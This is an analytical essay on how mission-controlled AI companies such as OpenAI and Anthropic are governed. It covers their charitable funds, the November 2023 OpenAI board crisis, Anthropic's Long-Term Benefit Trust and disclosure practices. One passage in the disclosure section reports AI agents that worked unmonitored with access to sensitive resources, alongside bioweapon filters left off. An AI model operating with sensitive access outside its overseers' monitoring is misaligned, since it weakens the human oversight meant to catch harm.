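Bankman-Fried also presented himself as a philanthropist worried about AI. Dario Amodei says Anthropic gave FTX non-voting shares and kept Bankman-Fried off the board. That caution proved useful when FTX collapsed in November 2022, because the bankruptcy administrators had to raise as much as they could for creditors, regardless of buyers' views on AI safety. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% and reports a sale to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million. That sale covered about two-thirds of the shares, and the administrators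 sold the rest later that year for about $450 million.

If the shares had carried votes, those votes would have gone to the highest bidders. A sympathetic investor can go bankrupt, die or change their mind, so a founder should ask what rights the next owner of the shares would have. Non-voting shares protect a company more reliably than a promise not to sell, which a bankruptcy court might set aside.

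### EleutherAI's corporate donors

EleutherAI's early donors Hugging Face and Stability AI both gain when good AI models are free to use. They received no shares for their gifts, because a nonprofit has none. Stability AI also supplied the computers for Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI published in 2023 so that researchers could study how models learn.

A donor of this kind influences research mainly through which projects it makes possible. It will more readily pay for a model it can build on than for a study that finds such models too dangerous to release. EleutherAI published its work, so a donor's rivals got the same models on the same day, which limited the donor's private benefit. But publication does not make up for research that nobody funded. A grant for general costs lets the recipient choose what to research, while a loan of computers for one training run does not.

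### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and gives

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which splits the total into $140.2 billion of shares in the company and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares.

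The rights are the Foundation's warrant, which depends on the share price rising more than tenfold, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalisation, so the share price would have to imply a value of at least $5 trillion. The $26.8 billion is an estimate of the warrant's value today. If the chance of such a rise were one in ten, the extra shares would have to be worth $268 billion when the Foundation received them to justify that estimate, before discounting for the wait.

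The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. Nearly all of that came from a single round in December, which the head of another California foundation called "an embarrassingly small amount", according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). A private foundation with the same assets would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity and has no minimum payout.

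The comparison for 2025 is a little unfair, because the Foundation received its shares only in late October. Its giving has since grown. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. That rate equals $1.5 billion a year, still less than 1% of its assets. The Foundation has also pledged $25 billion, without a timetable, for curing diseases and for technical work on making society resilient to AI. At the 2026 rate, it would need about 17 years to grant that much.

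Critics also worry that the grants will discourage criticism of OpenAI, and the evidence so far is mixed. PICO California, a community organising network in the coalition that has pressed regulators to scrutinise OpenAI, received $450,000 with no special limits on advocacy. It told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that it would stay in the coalition. But during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including coalition members, for internal communications about their organising and funding. A separate $2 million programme pays for research on harms from AI. OpenAI should not be choosing the researchers for this subject, but it could provide the money and let independent reviewers choose them.

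### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it published its listing documents. The 846.8 million shares it has put into the fund are worth about $70 billion at the listing price. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline.

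The fund's maximum size depends heavily on how Anthropic measures those rises. Suppose the company's value grows tenfold. If each step is a rise of 50% over the previous step, the company passes five steps, and the fund could reach 15%. If each step is half of the baseline value, the company passes 18 steps, and the fund could reach 41%. The board can decline to add anything in either case.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could mix different kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It says some problems, such as workers losing out to AI, may need bolder spending. It also ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

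That flexibility also means the fund lacks the outside protection a charity has. A charity must keep its assets for charitable purposes, and a state attorney general can go to court if it does not. Unless the fund's own rules prevent it, a later Anthropic board could probably take back shares that the fund had not yet given away, and creditors might be able to claim them if the company failed. Anthropic could make the commitment firmer by transferring a fixed part of the shares to an independent charity each year.

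EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the fund's governance and recipients were still undecided on 26 October. Anthropic owns the fund, so its board has the final say unless it delegates that power. The LTBT elects four of the seven directors, which gives the trustees indirect influence over the grants. Letting the trustees run the fund directly would be a mistake, because they would then manage some $70 billion of Anthropic stock, and their independence depends on having no financial interest in the company.

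Some corporate giving also helps sales. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, through its Claude Corps programme, pays fellows to work at nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free credits for its Claude models. The nonprofits may benefit a great deal, but by the time the credits run out they will also have built their work around Claude.

The fund's gifts will be much larger and harder to assess. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own public benefit. Publishing each grant's purpose, size and result would let outsiders assess the gifts themselves.

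### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price to value their stock at about $99 billion, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion. A month later, after the listing, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion, although the founders had not promised any more. Anthropic also matches employees' donations, sometimes with three times as much, and the value of these gifts also depends on the share price.

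The founders can withdraw the pledge, as Dina (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*. A founder who did so would harm their reputation but owe nothing. By contrast, Dario Amodei's proxies over two charities' shares are irrevocable, so those charities get the economic rights but cannot vote the shares against him.

Shareholders bear part of the cost of a company's charitable giving. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, by Weinberg, describes a large non-cash expense in the figures that Anthropic showed to prospective investors. Gifts of stock use no cash, but they leave other shareholders owning a smaller share of the company.

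The pledges make it less likely that the founders will put personal wealth ahead of safety. The founders still have a reason to want a high share price, because someone who wants to end a disease can do more with $16 billion than with $8 billion. The pledges may also make outsiders less willing to criticise Anthropic, because many charities hope for money from its founders and staff, and some of those charities study whether its models are safe.

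### Would a charity hold back the company that makes it rich?

Suppose the OpenAI Foundation's directors are considering a long delay to a model and expect it to cut the company's value by 5%. Based on their value at the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares would lose about $7 billion, seven times what the Foundation approved in grants over eight months of 2026. A director could sincerely believe that the delay would lead to deaths, because the lost money might have paid for medical research. The temptation to approve the release is then harder to resist than ordinary greed, since the director gains nothing personally and can feel generous about it.

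Bret Taylor's defence is that a more successful company gives the Foundation more to spend on its mission. That is true, and a good reason for a charity to own the shares. But the defence holds only when commercial success serves the mission, and a controlling body is most needed when it does not. The Foundation's safety committee has twice asked for delays, so the conflict has not made it passive. Those delays probably cost much less than 5% of the company's value.

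The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares without losing its power to appoint directors, which it holds through OpenAI Class N. If it sold half its shares and bought a broad range of other investments, the same delay would cost it about $3.5 billion. The coalition of nonprofits already wants it to diversify, mainly in case AI valuations collapse.

Selling tens of billions of dollars of shares could push the price down, and buyers might take it as a sign that the overseers had lost confidence. Once OpenAI is listed, the Foundation's directors will often know things about unreleased models that the public does not, and insider-trading law will limit when the Foundation can sell. Selling on a schedule fixed in advance would avoid much of this difficulty. If the Foundation sold 10% of its remaining shares every year, it would sell about 65% of its starting stake in ten years.

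The best argument against selling is that, in the future OpenAI's mission describes, AI could make its developers enormously rich and leave many people without work. A charity that kept its shares would then have far more to distribute. This is a serious reason to keep a large stake, but the people who hold it need not be the ones who decide whether a model is safe.

California separated charitable grantmaking from control of the company in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Their charitable assets went to new foundations with their own boards, such as the California Endowment. Those foundations could spend without worrying about the insurers' interests, but they had no control over the insurers. Critics of OpenAI also point to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which they say has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. That comparison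 had weakened by the time they made it, because the foundation's chair had just taken over the board of the drug company Novo Nordisk.

OpenAI could combine control with independence by using two charities. The Foundation would keep OpenAI Class N and the safety committee, and a second charity with different directors would own the ordinary shares and make the grants. Bosch has long separated voting rights from dividends in a similar way. The Foundation would lose the ordinary votes that help protect its directors from removal, though the second charity could agree to vote against such removals. The Foundation would not need the wealth from the ordinary shares to do its job, because OpenAI Group already has to provide the staff and research it reasonably needs.

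## Whether overseers can use their powers under pressure

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. It had the legal right to do so, and investors had no vote to stop it. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. Nearly all the staff had threatened to resign, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, had offered to hire them. The directors could have stayed in office, but the company might have lost almost all its staff.

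### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

Sutskever testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had thought about his concerns for roughly a year before the board acted, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. He set them out in a 52-page document, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. Toner testified that he then approached her, and that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour, not on any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

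| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Four directors dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. They announce that Altman was not "consistently candid" with them and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors and senior staff press for Altman's return, and talks begin. |
| Sunday 19 November | The talks stall over who will sit on the board. The directors replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new research team at Microsoft. |
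| Monday 20 November | More than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs it too and expresses regret. |
| Tuesday 21 November | Late in the evening, OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. |

Three of the four OpenAI directors who had approved Altman's dismissal resigned. Courthouse News reports that the jury in Musk's case saw texts in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed new board members. Microsoft had no vote on the board, and the new directors would supervise Altman.

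### What the directors could not command

OpenAI's board was in as strong a legal position when it agreed to reinstate Sam Altman in November 2023 as when it had dismissed him four days earlier. The directors gave way because other people controlled the money, labour and computers that OpenAI needed.

The dismissal came while employees were waiting to sell shares to outside investors. The deal, which closed the following February, valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of legal developments. Ignoring any new shares, stock worth $1 million at the lower valuation would be worth about $2.8 million at the higher one. After the dismissal, investors began to back out of buying employees' shares and considered valuing their own OpenAI shares at zero.

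The staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, had the computers they would need, and already had the right to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft could also have hurt OpenAI without hiring anyone, by cutting it off from Microsoft's servers. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that the work would then be "effectively paralyzed".

The directors might still have held out. Moving hundreds of people to another company takes time, and some of those who signed the letter might have stayed. But if the directors had guessed wrong, their research charity would have lost nearly all its researchers. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes Sutskever explaining that he did not want OpenAI to be destroyed. He also testified, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." A board cannot ignore its funders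 if its mission requires enormous computers.

### The amoral-drift argument

The Harvard Law Review chapter treats the crisis as a probable example of how people with profits at stake can defeat a mission. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for listed companies' tendency to give up their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by letting it pollute. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the result, so even those who would prefer a clean company may sell. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the dirtier policy before a bidder appears.

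Hart and Zingales suggested moving power from shareholders to the board or a founder. OpenAI and Anthropic did this, but the chapter argues that they guarded against ordinary shareholders when the greater danger comes from employees and suppliers who hold valuable shares, whom it calls superstakeholders. These people want profit as much as other shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

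Owning shares can make employees and suppliers want a company to take more risks. Employees who receive only a salary usually prefer a stable employer, and suppliers waiting for payment prefer a customer that avoids large risks. But shareholders gain hugely if a risk pays off, and AI researchers who lose their jobs can quickly find others. According to the chapter, becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) would probably not have prevented the drift, because that form gives directors more freedom without making them less dependent on staff and suppliers.

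This explains well why OpenAI's board lost to people who had no vote. It is less certain that the staff acted mainly for money. According to Sarkari Forms, an employee named Campbell testified that she signed the letter only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less devoted to safety. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite his own financial stake in OpenAI. People who care about the mission may still side with whoever seems able to keep the organisation together. If so, changing how a company pays its staff would solve only part of the problem.

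The chapter suggests tying pay to safety. Employees might receive more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if its models caused harm. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust could judge the results, since a board that had drifted from the mission might be too generous. But safety is hard to measure, and some dangers could take much longer than three years to appear. Another proposal is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's, so staff and investors would have a reason to defend the mission. But few investors would accept a low return for this purpose, and certainly not enough to fund a leading AI company.

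After a stock market listing, once any initial restrictions on selling end, Anthropic's employees will be able to sell shares on ordinary trading days, so a dismissal could not wreck a single sale that they had all been waiting for. But they would see the share price fall within minutes of an unpopular decision.

### The case that the board was badly prepared

A rival explanation is that OpenAI's board could have won if it had planned better. An outside law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed the events around Altman's dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about safety. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning the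 company's main partners and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected the decision to destabilise the company. OpenAI has not published the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

Testimony at the trial supports much of this criticism. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about what Altman had been less than candid about. Altman described the dismissal as an "incredible betrayal" for which the board gave little justification, according to Quartz (2026). Both men had reasons to criticise the board, but its public statement did give little explanation for the dismissal.

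The directors knew more than they told the staff. They had Sutskever's document. Murati later testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The board may have kept quiet to protect the executives who had complained or to avoid a lawsuit. But employees who had seen only a phrase about candour could not weigh the complaints against the danger to their company and their shares.

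The board also knew too little about OpenAI. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Directors who know this little about their company will probably struggle to predict how its staff will react to a dismissal. The Harvard Law Review chapter accepts that the board may have misread the staff and Microsoft, so it does not entirely reject this explanation.

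The choice of successor was another weakness. Murati lasted two days as interim chief executive. During the crisis she exchanged texts with Altman, who asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. "Sam this is very bad," she replied, according to Fortune (2026). Her replacement, Shear, came from outside the company and had almost no time to win over staff who were already organising against the board.

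The two explanations are compatible. Microsoft and the employees had too much at stake to accept the dismissal easily, however well the board had prepared. The board's silence probably helped turn strong resistance into a nearly unanimous letter. A better-prepared board might have kept enough people to survive Microsoft's offer, though nobody can know. A designer should start with preparation, because it is far easier than ending a company's dependence on its main supplier.

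### How Inflection lost its staff without a vote

In March 2024, four months after its offer to OpenAI's staff, Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, was a PBC, and Microsoft was one of its investors. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models, and Inflection used the money to compensate its investors.

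Inflection still had its charter and its stated public benefit, but it had lost most of the people who could pursue that benefit. It found a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to businesses. A Delaware company normally needs a shareholder vote to merge or to sell substantially all of its assets. But employees can resign without a vote, and a company can usually license its technology without one if it keeps the right to use it. A trust or foundation that could veto only a sale of the company could not have used that power at Inflection.

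Inflection's leaders took part in the move and its investors got money back, so this was not a hostile raid. The case shows how little a controlling body may be able to do once the founders want to leave. At OpenAI, Microsoft's offer was dangerous mainly because Altman and Brockman had accepted it first.

A company can make such a departure harder but can't prevent it. California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A strategic investor could promise not to recruit a company's staff in large groups, although competition law limits such promises. The controlling body could also require its approval for any licence that would let another company continue the company's main research. The threshold for approval would have to be high, or the body would end up reviewing ordinary sales to customers.

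Merger law may also offer some protection. Britain's competition regulator decided it could review Microsoft's hiring from Inflection as a merger, but cleared the deal in September 2024. The regulator was assessing whether the deal would harm competition, not how it would affect Inflection's mission.

### What Anthropic's trustees have done

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have used their power to choose directors. But Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised what Vas Narasimhan would bring to the board when the company announced that the trustees had chosen him. Because management welcomed his appointment, it did not test whether the trustees could appoint a director whom management opposed.

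The trustees also receive information before Anthropic releases a model, including its reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The company consults them on changes to its safety policy, and they can ask for an outside review of its risk reports. This is much better than learning about a launch when the public does. But the company writes most of what the trustees read, and they cannot veto a release.

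The trustees reportedly supported a limited release of Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking skills. This is weak evidence of their power, because management wanted the limits too and the trustees did not have to overrule anyone. It would be more informative to know whether the trustees have ever asked for a restriction that the company first resisted.

There is no public sign that the trustees have removed a director. They may never have had a reason to, or they may have avoided a conflict they expected to lose. One of their four directors could also be hard to remove. Employees can vote to reject the trust's choice for that seat, and they can also vote to block the trustees from removing that director without cause, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's staff could therefore stop such a removal without threatening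 to resign, as OpenAI's staff did to overturn a decision. A vote is less destructive than a mass resignation, but it could still leave in place a director whom the trustees no longer trust.

Trustees are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, but they will find it harder to oppose executives who might later offer them a job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of this job affected his decisions as a trustee. Anthropic could reduce the concern by barring former trustees from working for it for two years. A few candidates might then decline to serve, but probably not many.

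Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees might therefore have to persuade their directors to claim that decision and then to overrule management.

If those directors dismissed the chief executive, Anthropic would be better placed than OpenAI was in 2023. It buys computing power from several companies, so no single supplier would have the leverage Microsoft had over OpenAI. It also has enough cash to survive a pause in investment. Its greatest weakness would be that its seven co-founders might leave together and take many colleagues with them. Their special share would not stop them from leaving.

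### Who decided in the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic kept a costly commitment in 2026, but its management seems to have made the decision. In February Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to remove Claude's limits on military use or lose a $200 million contract. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Amodei refused to remove the limits, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

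Anthropic challenged the designation in court with mixed results, which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A company that can enforce limits on its models may look less reliable to a customer that wants no limits.

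The $200 million contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the contract was worth a little over 1% of that. The designation could cost Anthropic more, because it may deter other customers who work with the government. When it refused, Anthropic could not have known how much it would lose in total, so the decision is better evidence of commitment than the contract's value suggests.

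The decision is much weaker evidence that the trust works. Hegseth addressed his ultimatum to Amodei, who publicly refused it. The trust's directors were not yet a majority of the board. Neither Anthropic nor the trustees have published any board vote or advice on the matter. The trustees may have encouraged Amodei in private, and a chief executive with a supportive board can more easily turn down a powerful customer. But the public evidence suggests that management made the decision.

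The founders can fairly cite the dispute as a reason to trust them with so many votes, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had wanted to give way and the trustees had not. The trustees would have had only days to learn of the plan, persuade or replace their directors, and get the board to act before management signed. Their power would have been easier to use if the charter had required the company to notify the trust before dropping a published limit on military use.

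### Signs that a power is usable

Before a crisis, someone judging a controlling body can check whether it has what OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. The table applies four such tests to the two largest examples.

| Sign | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The safety committee's chair receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive | Trustees receive reports before releases, but the company may refuse some requests |
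| Its own staff and lawyers | No public sign of staff who help oversee the company | None publicly known |
| A successor plan | None published | None published |
| Prior use against management's wishes | The safety committee has formally asked for two delays | None publicly known |

Overseers need some information that management did not select. They could meet safety researchers without executives present and give the researchers a confidential way to report concerns. Such reports can be wrong or motivated by self-interest, so overseers also need staff who can check them. Even two or three experienced people and a law firm that does no work for the company would help part-time trustees a great deal.

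An oversight body can keep its successor plan secret and still tell outsiders that it has one. The plan should name someone who has agreed to serve and whom senior staff would probably accept. It should also include a lawyer-approved statement of reasons and a list of the suppliers and investors to call in the first hour. The company's contracts could guarantee computing power for six months after any change of chief executive. Suppliers would probably charge little for that promise, since they would still be paid.

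An oversight body's past use of its powers matters because it shows staff and suppliers that the body's decisions stand. Delaying a release by two weeks can show this with little disruption. But such a delay is weak evidence that the same body could dismiss a popular chief executive, so the other three signs still matter even when a body has used its powers before.

Overseers with effective powers may use them badly. In a paper abstract reproduced by LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that Ben & Jerry's guardians, the only earlier example, harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. A single ice cream company is weak evidence about AI companies. Fried made a broader and more persuasive point to Fortune, that a structure has to work for decades, including under successors who are less agreeable than the present directors.

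A charter could guard against rash decisions by requiring overseers to give written reasons to an independent lawyer before they dismiss a chief executive, except in emergencies. The lawyer could not veto the dismissal and would have to reply within a few days. Under such a rule, OpenAI's directors would have had to show their evidence to someone outside the board and could have learned how weak their public explanation would look.

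## What these companies promise to disclose, and how to check it

An AI company can be open about its models' abilities, tests, safeguards and accidents but secretive about who controls the company, or the other way round. Information about control covers who appoints the directors, who can change how they are appointed, what investors were promised and which overseers have conflicts of interest.

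In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors. The lapse lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's report also described AI agents that had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Yet the public still could not read the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust.

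### How the trust agreement became public

Outsiders learned the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in stages over three years.

| Date | Source | What outsiders could see | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Accounts by Anthropic, its lawyers and Vox | The trust's purpose, first trustees and timetable for electing directors | The agreement itself and every voting threshold in it |
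| 7 October 2026 | The charter filed in Delaware | Who fills each board seat, the chief executive's casting vote, the trust's right to advance notice | The trust agreement, voting agreement and investors' rights agreement |
| 26 October 2026 | The registration statement and its 33 exhibits | The trust and founder agreements, investors' rights and the founders' 50.1% | Many prices, revenue targets and milestones in supply contracts |

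In 2023, neither Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* nor its lawyers' account, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, gave the two most important numbers, the override threshold and the shareholding needed to enforce the trust.

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least the rules for changing it, and to promise to announce any change. Failing that, he suggested letting an auditor read the agreement and publish an impression of it. One person who replied had often asked Anthropic's staff to clarify its commitments, and each time the staff said they could not.

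A company has some reason to keep an override threshold secret, because a hostile investor could learn from it how many votes to collect. But another reader expected that Anthropic's major investors already knew the terms. If so, the secrecy mainly kept them from the public, whom the trust is meant to serve.

Outsiders could get the charter from Delaware, but it repeatedly referred to documents that the state does not hold. Loops inferred from the charter that the trust was probably party to a voting agreement, which might oblige it to choose directors in certain ways. An earlier version of the charter required either 61% of the directors or one investor-elected director to approve certain decisions, but the list of those decisions was in another secret agreement.

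On 22 October, Bilanz still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the US securities regulator because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had submitted a draft of the filing confidentially, so outsiders had less than a month to study the exhibits before trading began.

Besides the override threshold, a reader of the trust agreement should look for the shareholding needed to enforce the agreement and any limit on whom the trustees may elect. Redactions in other documents also matter. Rijo explains that the rules let a company black out immaterial contract terms that it treats as confidential. A revenue target may be too small to matter to an investor in a company worth $1.5 trillion, but it could help an outsider estimate the cost of a safety pause.

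The agreement sets out the trustees' powers but doesn't record how they use them. The trustees write a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. They could use it to list each director they elected or removed, and each request for information that the company refused.

### What OpenAI's former staff could not say

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and never to mention that they had made the promise. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

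Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to former employees' shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told them that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise.

This kind of secrecy does more damage than an unpublished contract, because former employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders that a company is not following its own policies. The ban on mentioning the promise made this worse, because outsiders who heard no complaints from former staff could not tell whether they were content or had promised not to complain.

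Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included clauses similar to OpenAI's, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A simple check is to ask a company for its standard exit agreement, then ask several former employees whether they signed anything else.

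### OpenAI's tax filings and state agreements

The OpenAI Foundation's public tax return lists its directors, its highest-paid staff, its grants and its dealings with related organisations. The return arrives late, because a charity can get extensions that delay its 2025 return until November 2026. It covers the Foundation but not the company, which does nearly all the work on AI.

Small changes in these returns can be informative. Ebrahim, the scholar of nonprofits, noticed that OpenAI's 2023 return gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and that the 2024 return left out "safely". A journalist or regulator could reasonably ask who approved the change, though it does not prove that OpenAI cares less about safety.

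For years, OpenAI also stated in its tax returns that the public could ask for its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy. Wired reported in January 2024 that when it asked for them, OpenAI provided only a limited financial statement and said its policy had changed. Few people test such promises, though anyone can do so by requesting the documents.

The best public source on who controls OpenAI is the agreement that California's attorney general published in October 2025. It describes the Foundation's powers in far more detail than Anthropic had disclosed about its trust by then. But the contract and board resolution that define the safety committee's approval right have not been published. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure.

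For about a year, OpenAI was more open than Anthropic about control. Anthropic probably overtook it with the October 2026 filing, and OpenAI's registration statement is still confidential.

### Two attempts to keep score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what developers disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier.

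The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and depends more on judgment. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the companies' grades for governance and information sharing, alongside the transparency scores of the eight developers that both indices cover.

| Developer | Mission-controlled? | Transparency score, 2025 | Governance grade, 2026 | Information-sharing grade, 2026 |
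|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 46 | B | B+ |
| Google | No | 41 | C- | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35 | C | B- |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 | F | D- |
| Meta | No | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | No | 26 | D- | D |
| Mistral | No | 18 | F | D- |
| xAI | No | 14 | F | D |

The average transparency score fell partly because the test changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised its indicators and raised the standard for several of them. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic did not submit one in 2025, so the researchers collected its information themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so Anthropic might have scored higher if it had done the same.

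The governance grade is a weaker guide to who controls a company than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns the company's structure and mandate. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A B for Anthropic could therefore reflect approval of its trust or of its whistleblowing policy. The reviewers could not have considered the trust agreement, because Anthropic published it almost five months after the cut-off.

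The experts also had less information about some companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain their low grades. The institute's tie to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn is another reason to be cautious about the grades.

### Do mission-controlled companies disclose more?

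Anthropic and OpenAI score no higher on the transparency index than the other eleven companies, averaging 40.5 compared with 40.7. IBM, an ordinary listed company that sells mainly to other businesses, received the highest score in the index's history, 95.

It may be fairer to compare the two mission-controlled companies with other large American developers of general-purpose models. Google, Amazon and Meta average 37, which is 3.5 points below the average for Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic and OpenAI are 11 points apart, about three times that gap. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

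The Safety Index is more favourable to mission control, since Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest governance grades. But this is partly circular, because companies get credit for the structure itself under one indicator. With only two such companies in the sample, nobody can separate the effect of the structure from that of the people who chose it. Founders who worry about AI are likely both to set up a trust and to publish risk reports.

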